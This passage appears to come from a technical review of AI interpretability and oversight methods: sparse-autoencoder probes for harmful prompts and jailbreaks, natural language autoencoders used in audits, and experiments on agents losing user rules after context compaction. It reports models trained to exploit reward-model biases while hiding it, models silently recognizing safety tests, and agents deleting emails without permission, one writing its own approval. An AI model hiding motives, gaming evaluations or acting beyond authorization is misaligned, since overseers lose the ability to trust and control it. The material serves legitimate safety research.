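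Probes were trained on the raw activations, on selected SAE features, and on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. For the reconstructions, the paper reports how far the AUC fell below the raw probe's. Subtracting those losses from the raw probe's AUC gives the AUCs in the second and third rows.

| Input to the probe | Similar prompts | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
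| Reconstruction from the original SAE | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Reconstruction from an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| About 20 selected features | nearly perfect | clearly below raw |
| One selected feature | could not fit even the training data | below raw, though sometimes close |

On familiar prompts, harmful and harmless prompts could be told apart almost as well from the reconstruction as from the original. On the shifted set, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored higher than a harmful one rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss.

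Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. However, the drop may also have occurred because the probe trained on reconstructions relied more on patterns that held only in the training data, even if the reconstructions of the new prompts still contained the right information. Training a diagnostic probe on reconstructions of some of the new prompts and testing it on the rest would help distinguish these explanations.

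The result for selected features has other possible causes, because the reconstruction can contain less than the full code does. Since the SAE's decoder is linear,

w·x̂ = (W_Dᵀw)·h + w·b_D

so every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the full code. A probe limited to 20 features has no such guarantee. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or that the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. Misleading patterns may also have features as clear as those for harmful intent, in which case using fewer features does not favour the right ones.

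These two studies suggest that raw activations are the better default when the decision is known in advance and has labelled examples. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple linear probe worked, and they expect such probes to be useful for low-compute monitoring of deployed models.

### Better reconstructions and better probes

Whether better reconstruction goes with better probing depends on how the reconstruction was improved. One way to improve it is to allow more active features. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the average number of active features from 55 to 501 cut one SAE family's reconstruction error by 59 percent on Pythia-160m, a small language model. Kantamneni and colleagues found on Gemma that SAEs with more active features also gave better probes.

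A larger dictionary can reduce the error too. With 160 active features, increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 entries lowered the error of Yin and colleagues' TopK SAEs by 24 percent. But dictionary size made little difference to Kantamneni and colleagues' probes. The two studies used different models, so they are only rough evidence that the two kinds of improvement have different effects.

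Yin and colleagues made a more direct comparison, at nearly equal sparsity. They replaced the fixed rule that decides how strongly a feature is active with a flexible curve learned in training, then trained the SAE further. For an SAE with 16,384 features, of which about 160 were active, the reconstruction error fell 35 percent, from 0.0212 to 0.0138. The average accuracy of probes on eight classification tasks went from 93.69 to 93.71 percent, a difference within the noise.

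They ran this test to check that better reconstruction had not damaged the features, and the results support that conclusion. They are weaker evidence about whether better reconstruction can improve probing, because the probes used the whole code and some tasks left little room for improvement. For example, accuracy on a task based on European Parliament texts was 99.96 percent before and after. The comparison also covers only one pair of SAEs and no shifted data, where reconstruction mattered most in the DeepMind study.

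An SAE that is worse at reconstruction can still support better probes. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were slightly worse at reconstruction than the other types for a given sparsity, but they did best on most of the tests in *SAEBench*, including one that trains probes on very few features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant rise in probe performance over time. They conclude in a blog post that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

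Small differences between probe scores can also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the *SAEBench* tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For single-feature probes on the original five datasets, accuracies from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. For a version that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the threshold is 0.004.

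Chanin then trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each. On nine of the benchmark scores, including single-feature probing with the original datasets, the best-scoring SAE was different for each seed. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other score. This makes it attractive for tuning, but it may still be irrelevant to a particular decision.

### Checking what a probe relies on

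A successful probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the label. Early in their project, Smith and colleagues discovered that their harmless prompts included questions but their harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have separated them by detecting question marks. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished human-written text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. The AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space.

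An ordinary held-out test set can't show whether a probe relies on something that merely correlates with the label, because the test set contains the same correlation. The test needs examples where likely correlations don't hold, such as harmful questions and harmless instructions, new topics, other languages and unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that passes may still rely on a correlation that nobody thought to test.

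Control labels test whether a flexible probe can score well by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, kept it the same in training and testing, and compared the probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the real ones. A probe could predict the random labels only by memorizing which word had which label. For a safety dataset built from templates, a tester can likewise give each template a random label. If the probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts harm, its score on harm may reflect recognition of templates. Control labels do not detect reliance on a feature that merely correlates with harm, such as a question mark, because a probe can fail on random labels and still use a real pattern in the data.

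The activation may also contain a fact that the model does not use. This does not affect an external monitor as long as the probe keeps working, because the probe makes the decision. It does matter for explaining or predicting the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed information from a model's representations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much the model relied on that property.

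RAVEL, one of the tests in *SAEBench*, checks whether altering SAE features can change one fact in a model's answers without changing others. In its standard example, the experimenter copies some feature strengths from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", decodes the altered features and puts the result back into the model. If the features separate the facts well, the model will then output that Paris is in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

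Two other tests in *SAEBench* also intervene on SAE features, but measure only the effect on probes. One sets the features associated with a misleading cue to zero and checks whether a biased probe improves. The other removes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. Neither test reruns the language model, so they don't show what the model relies on. Chanin found both unreliable. When the tests removed 500 features, their scores fell as the SAE received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

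A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. It may be too simple, badly trained, or applied to the wrong layer or token. Using stronger probes, more data and all tokens can reveal information that the first probe missed, but continued failure does not prove that the information is absent. Proving absence requires calculating the best possible prediction rule, which is practical only for a small set of discrete features.

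### Searching for features nobody has labelled

Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it. Defenders of SAEs can therefore argue that the detection studies use a task that favours supervised methods, and that SAEs are mainly useful for revealing things nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark problem by inspecting the SAE features that best separated their two datasets, and they doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. They removed the pattern before training any of the probes they compared, so the nearly perfect raw probe had already benefited from an SAE.

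Kantamneni and colleagues had similar success with CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the official label for 25 percent of them. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels.

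Ordinary probes, which are trained on raw activations, could also help find these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe for AI-written text over millions of tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Their ordinary probe for grammar also made predictions that differed from many of the wrong labels in CoLA. SAEs remain more convenient for such searches because they split a prediction into several features that a person can inspect separately, and public websites already describe many of these features.

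The descriptions can be wrong, however. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

The dictionary may also lack the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features in a synthetic test. Real activations may differ from synthetic ones, but an auditor who finds no suspicious feature in an SAE still has little evidence that the model's activations contain none.

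## Reconstruction tests on activations turned into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into ordinary text, which an auditor can read directly without deciding beforehand what to look for. Researchers train and score NLAs by reconstruction, meaning how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude models before release, as they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

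### Training on a round trip

An NLA describes the activations at one layer of one target model. Its two parts both start as copies of that model.

The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, at most about 500 tokens in all.

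The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. It never receives the original activation or the conversation, so any information specific to that activation has to come from the description.

The score is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

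Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers scale the vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so the squared error is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity) and depends only on the angle between them.

Plain copies of the target produced nonsense because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

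Reinforcement learning then raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor also trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The reward does not depend on whether a description is true or even readable. Readability comes from the warm start and from a penalty for drifting from the warm-started model. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

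### The auditing game and the Opus 4.6 audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions help an auditor reach the right conclusion about a model with a known hidden motive. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on data that included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model and succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

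According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of audits. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. The NLA's text descriptions therefore gave agents useful information that they rarely obtained otherwise, though most audits with an NLA still failed.

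The NLA added nothing when agents could search the pretraining documents, because searching worked well by itself. NLAs helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained at a later layer named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the fictional study, so some of the information in the descriptions may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activation.

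In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then checked by other means. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the reply began, and in one case before anything in the prompt pointed to Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such data. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it computed before the tool call. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features affect an output, supported this explanation.

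The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognized a safety test without saying so, because good behaviour in a test the model recognizes is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any token referred to a test. Anthropic reports such signs in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in them. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1 percent in real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate.

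In a blackmail test, the model openly stated its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the descriptions revealed it. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of this gap, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside an open statement did not mention a test. An auditor who read only the descriptions would have missed suspicions the model had stated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

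### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract each checkable claim about the input text and compare it with that text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, for instance, a description cited a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the variance explained rose.

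The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and giving little weight to a detail that appears only once.

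These checks cover only claims about the input. Claims about what the model intends or believes usually have no ground truth to check against, so their error rate is unknown.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, argues that reconstruction tests measure the wrong property. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs text that distinguishes it from other activations, but that text can be wrong about what the activation does in the model. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough to identify the activation. Removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class,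 could then have little effect on the reconstruction score.

The paper interprets the deletion results in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. This difference would be expected if reconstruction measures closeness to the text, but not if it measures truth, since both kinds of claim are false.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues appears to show that interpretive words matter too. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. According to the October paper, the word did move the reconstruction,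 but the evidence came from the change in the model's behaviour, and the reconstruction score alone would not have provided it.

The same paper questions the results on test awareness. Realistic rewording would also lower the measured rate if the activation represented how artificial a prompt looks, rather than a belief that the prompt is a test. The objection is reasonable because those experiments don't distinguish between the two. Either interpretation would still be a warning to an auditor that the test may not resemble real use.

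### How a misleading description scores well

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, then picked the description whose vector was closer to the real activation. It picked the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was a copy of the right description with a single claim changed, it picked the right one only 60.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 47.1 to 72.8 percent); guessing would give 50 percent.

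In one copy, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï reports how much different changes increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation on average. With the original description, that angle was about 22 degrees. The last column converts these averages into squared error.

| Text given to the reconstructor | Average increase in angle | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
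| Original description | – | 0.1456 |
| Same description with one claim changed | 0.06° | 0.1464 |
| Light paraphrase with the same claims | 1.78° | 0.1698 |
| Description of another activation | 23.86° | 0.6072 |

Rewording a description without changing its meaning raised reconstruction error about 30 times as much as changing one of its claims. For a safety decision, that claim could be whether the user had authorized an action.

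The judge had an advantage over human readers because it could compare each candidate with the real activation. But Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, and some of their claims were probably false. Changing a false claim would not make a description worse, which would pull the result towards 50 percent. The test also covered only 35 conversations, one NLA and claims that a reader could check in the transcript.

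The earlier bound on the error rate for a balanced yes-or-no fact leads to the same conclusion. That bound is the unexplained share of the variance divided by the fact's own share. With 80 percent of the variance explained, the bound falls below the 50 percent error rate of guessing only if the fact accounts for more than 40 percent of the variance. Few safety-relevant facts are likely to account for that much.

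An NLA can also score well by copying its input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained one NLA on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions contained long verbatim quotations. A reconstructor they trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. An auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing from such quotations, so a developer who reports a reconstruction score should also report this baseline.

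The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle also develop a private code that looks like English but means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. Denamganaï found that a paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as substituting another activation's description did. The misleading descriptions found so far are therefore mostly wrong or incomplete when read as ordinary English.

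### Audit tasks on Qwen3-8B

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether better reconstruction correlates with better answers to an auditor's questions. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tracked their scores on several tasks during training.

Some tasks concerned knowledge that the model has but does not state reliably. Qwen had to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book excerpt or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions thus made information the model already had easier to use. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for these questions.

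Another task was to find the cause of an error. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark always appeared next to the correct option, until the last question, where it appeared next to a wrong one. The researchers tested whether the mark had misled Qwen by removing it and seeing whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had misled Qwen.

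All scores rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the task scores diverged:

| What the judge had to find in the description | Trend after step 100 |
|---|---|
| Period of a book excerpt | fell |
| Plausible method behind a mathematical answer | fell |
| Age group of a blogger | flat |
| Whether a misleading mark caused an error | flat |
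| Secret word that a model was trained to conceal | rose for most of training |
| Concept that the researchers had added to the activations | rose for most of training |

A developer who picked the version with the best reconstruction would therefore get one that does worse on some audit tasks than an earlier version. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction displace details useful to an auditor. The flat scores may instead occur because the activations contain little more of the relevant information. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several interpretability methods, including NLAs, predicted the effect of changes to a prompt no better than a method that used only the transcript.

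Together, three changes to the method raised most of the task scores. The verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. In a short final phase, a judge model also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The judge's feedback made the descriptions substantially more accurate but somewhat less sensitive to added concepts. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by producing vague descriptions. For example, it described a Korean language event only as an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". None of the changes helped with the blogger's age or the misleading mark.

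Describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so long transcripts need further compression. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them made a concealed word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at one token. But averaging also made fabricated information easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage. The right amount of averaging therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for.

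### Fine-tuned models with a concealed word

Auditors often need to examine a fine-tuned version of a model that already has an NLA. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this case on four models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Each model had 20 fine-tuned versions, each concealing a different secret word. For every version, the team subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and had the NLA describe the difference. The prompts never mentioned the secret word.

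The descriptions named the secret word for most of the versions. The word was often easiest to recover from tokens before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not have to generate any text. A few words were false alarms. For example, the NLAs mentioned "book" for nearly every version.

Reconstruction scores for the fine-tuned models' activations predicted these results poorly. On prompts about the secret-word game, variance explained dropped by an average of 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.02 for Gemma-3-12B, yet Gemma-3-12B had the weakest recovery of the four models. The comparison is indirect because the reconstruction scores were for whole activations, while the recovery test used activation differences.

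Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the hidden word. On versions not used in training, the share of descriptions that named it rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B. But the Qwen descriptions became less likely to contain words such as "hint" or "secret", which suggest that the model is hiding something. Evidence of concealment may matter more to an auditor than the word itself.

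The method did worse on models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. Agents with NLA descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.55 for the best alternative and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format and mentioned the relevant subject only in passing, so the agent often overlooked it.

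### Deciding from the text

A good reconstruction score is evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation and is probably right about its general theme. That is enough for an auditor choosing which transcripts to investigate. But the score is not evidence that any particular statement in the description is true, and an auditor's decision about whether to make an accusation or change the training data may depend on one statement.

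Statements about the conversation can be checked against the transcript. For statements about the model's aims, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a test based on an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The auditor edits the statement and runs the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction does not change, the score provides no support for the statement. If it does change, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the statement predicts. A negative result is hard to interpret because such interventions are unreliable, and the one in the rhyme experiment worked only about half the time.

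Clearing a model requires stronger evidence, because the auditor must know how often the descriptions omit a real problem. The reconstruction score does not measure this. An auditor can estimate it only by testing the descriptions on models with known problems, as in the auditing game, but a real hidden motive may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

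## Controlled experiments on summaries of agent conversations

A summary of a conversation is easier to test than a description of an activation, because a tester can read both the original and the summary and let the same agent continue from either. Wang et al. and Chen ran controlled experiments that placed a known rule in a conversation and compacted the conversation into a summary. They then measured retention (whether the summary still contained the rule) and compliance (whether the agent obeyed the rule afterwards).

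### What triggers compaction and what the summary should contain

Most agent software compacts a conversation only when the context window is nearly full. Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does so at 90 percent of the window by default. Anthropic's service uses a fixed number of tokens, with a default of 150,000 and a minimum of 50,000, according to its developer page *Compaction*.

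In Anthropic's default prompt, the summary's stated purpose is to let the model "continue to make progress towards solving the task". The prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention rules or limits. A prompt supplied by the developer replaces the default entirely.

Wang and colleagues compared this prompt with the Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses. The Pi prompt is a template with sections for the user's constraints and preferences, the goal, progress, and next steps. It requires each section to be concise.

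### A simulated inbox

In the inbox experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, without acting until the user told it to. The delete tool had no approval step, so the instruction to wait was the only safeguard against premature deletion. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens, using the Pi prompt.

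The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue." or "Keep going." None of the phrases authorized a deletion. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, with the same summaries and mailbox, the agent deleted emails in 13.

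The rule survived in 5 of the 20 summaries, and therefore in 25 sessions. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 had lost the rule. These counts give the violation rates:

| Rule in the summary | Sessions | With deletions | Without deletions | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 | 23 | 8% |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 | 47 | 37% |

The difference is large, but the 25 sessions in the first row come from only five summaries, which may have been better in other ways. In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines a related error, in which an agent's own summary adds a rule that nobody gave.

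Repeating the rule is a cleaner test because nothing else differed between the two conditions. The fall from 30 to 13 sessions shows that the missing rule caused many of the deletions.

The comparison with behaviour before compaction is weaker than "0 of 100" suggests. The 100 sessions share 20 histories, so there were only 20 independent chances for an early deletion. The agent was also still reading the inbox before compaction and may not have reached the stage when it would have started deleting. A full run without compaction was impossible because the inbox was larger than the model's context window.

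The table also shows why a tester needs to measure both retention and behaviour. In 47 sessions, the summary had lost the rule but the agent still deleted nothing. A tester who checked only retention would have predicted too many violations, and one who checked only behaviour would have passed these sessions even though the summary lacked any instruction to wait.

Retaining a rule does not guarantee compliance either. The rule was in the agent's context in all 13 sessions with deletions after the reminder. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

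### Retention in ConPACT

Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, ConPACT, with 15 rules of five types. The types cover what the agent may do, what information it may use or reveal, how it should work, which of several equivalent options it should prefer, and how it should format its replies. They inserted each rule into 50 histories in each of three settings (tool use, web research and ordinary chat), for 750 cases per setting. In the main test, the histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and the rule appeared in the first user message after the words "For the rest of this session."

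Two compaction methods that did not use a language model to write a summary lost nearly every rule. One kept only the five most recent turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, used a small classifier to decide which tokens to keep. The table shows the percentage of rules that the written summaries retained.

| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
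| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Mean retention across all eight methods and three settings was 17 percent, but this average is a poor guide to any particular system. GPT-5.4-mini retained 50 percent on average, while the other methods retained only 6 percent. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on fewer cases and on longer histories of 220,000 tokens. They did not test flagship models with context windows of up to a million tokens because it would have cost too much.

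A section for constraints in the template helped greatly in some settings but not in others. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the rules in research histories but 6.7 percent in chats. The standard research history has a single user message containing the task and the rule. The standard chat history has about 257 user messages from 128 conversations, so the summarizer has to find the rule among many old requests.

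Retention also fell as the histories grew. In the tool-use setting, it was about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens. The summaries hardly got longer as the histories did. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token history.

The summaries were also most likely to lose rules that the user gave before work began. For tool-use histories of 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 percent of rules from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle one and 80 percent from the last. When the histories were half as long, it kept 59 percent from the first message and 81 percent from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of position to the distance between the rule and the summarization instruction, which comes at the end.

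Compacting earlier, while the history is still short, could easily lose the benefit these results suggest, because it also means more compactions per session. Wang and colleagues measured only one compaction at a time. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds.

The rule was generally somewhat more likely to be retained when users called it an important constraint. Repeating it also helped, though the benefit levelled off at around 30 mentions. Rules about how to work were the least likely to be retained, and Salle and colleagues found that such rules also fare badly in real coding sessions.

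### How much of a rule's effect remains

To measure compliance, Wang and colleagues gave a model the compacted context and a request with two possible responses. For example, the rule might be to show the user every message before sending it, and the request might be to email Sarah that the user will be late. The model chooses between showing a draft and sending the email.

A model that has never received the rule will still choose the compliant response some of the time. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b did so in 46.1 percent of cases. The researchers therefore calculate effective retention, which measures how much of the rule's possible benefit remains after compaction:

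effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) / (compliance with the rule added after the summary − compliance without the rule)

With Anthropic's prompt, compliance was 58.5 percent after compaction and 98.3 percent when the researchers added the rule after the summary. Effective retention was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1), or about 24 percent. Retention would have looked much better if judged by the raw compliance rate alone.

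They repeated the test with two other models reading the same compacted contexts:

| Compliance in the tool-use setting (%) | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 46.1 | 44.5 | 37.9 |
| Full history with the rule at the start | 65.1 | 45.7 | 39.3 |
| Compacted history | 58.5 | 59.8 | 45.8 |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98.3 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
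| Effective retention | 23.8 | 27.6 | 12.8 |

A rule at the start of a 100,000-token history had almost no effect on Qwen and Gemma, although it was in the context word for word. Both models complied more often after compaction than before, even though most summaries had lost the rule. Compaction therefore explains only part of the low effective retention. The formula compares the summary with the best possible placement of the rule, but the models often failed to use the rule at all in a long history, even before compaction.

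Another weakness of the formula is that it counts any change in behaviour caused merely by a shorter context as an effect of the rule, because the baseline without the rule uses the full history. The results for LLMLingua-2 in the tool-use setting reveal this problem, since the method kept none of the rules yet had an effective retention of 7.5 percent. A better baseline would be a compacted history that never contained the rule, which the researchers already produce for the condition in which they add the rule at the end.

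The most natural part of ConPACT has no baseline of this kind. It pairs 126 constraints that people wrote in GitHub issues with records of coding agents working on those issues. No method retained more than 28.6 percent of these constraints, yet compliance was 83.3 percent with the method that retained the most and 80.2 percent with LLMLingua-2, which retained 0.8 percent. Perhaps the model would often have complied even without the constraints. The researchers could not measure this because the agents had seen the constraints while working, so deleting the original sentences would not remove their influence from the record.

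### Violations with and without the rule in ConstraintRot

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, has nine tasks. In each, a message states a rule, a series of harmless steps fills the context, and a final request invites the agent to break the rule. The agent must answer with a single tool call. A program, rather than a language model, judges compliance by checking the call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain.

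Seven models ran every task three times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. In the table, each percentage for a single model is based on 27 episodes, and each overall percentage is based on 189.

| Violations (%) | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
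| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 47 | 0 | 30 |

The first column is needed to interpret the last. Without any rule, the agents did the forbidden thing in 47 percent of episodes and behaved acceptably in the other 53 percent, so the rule could prevent violations only in that 47 percent. After compaction, the agents behaved acceptably in 70 percent of episodes. Using the condition with the rule in view (100 percent) as the upper limit, effective retention is (70 − 53) / (100 − 53), or 36 percent, meaning the rule still prevented a little over a third of the violations.

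DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction (16 violations) than when it had never received them (10), and so did Kimi (16 against 13). Chen's explanation is that the summary presents the pending task as normal while omitting the rule. This is possible, but the differences could also be chance.

The effect also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Five of the tasks use organizational rules, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 33 to 67 percentage points, with an average of 50. The other four use safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations of these norms rose by 0 to 14 points, with an average of 6. The overall figure of 30 percent therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and would have been about 6 if the benchmark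 had included only widely recognized harms.

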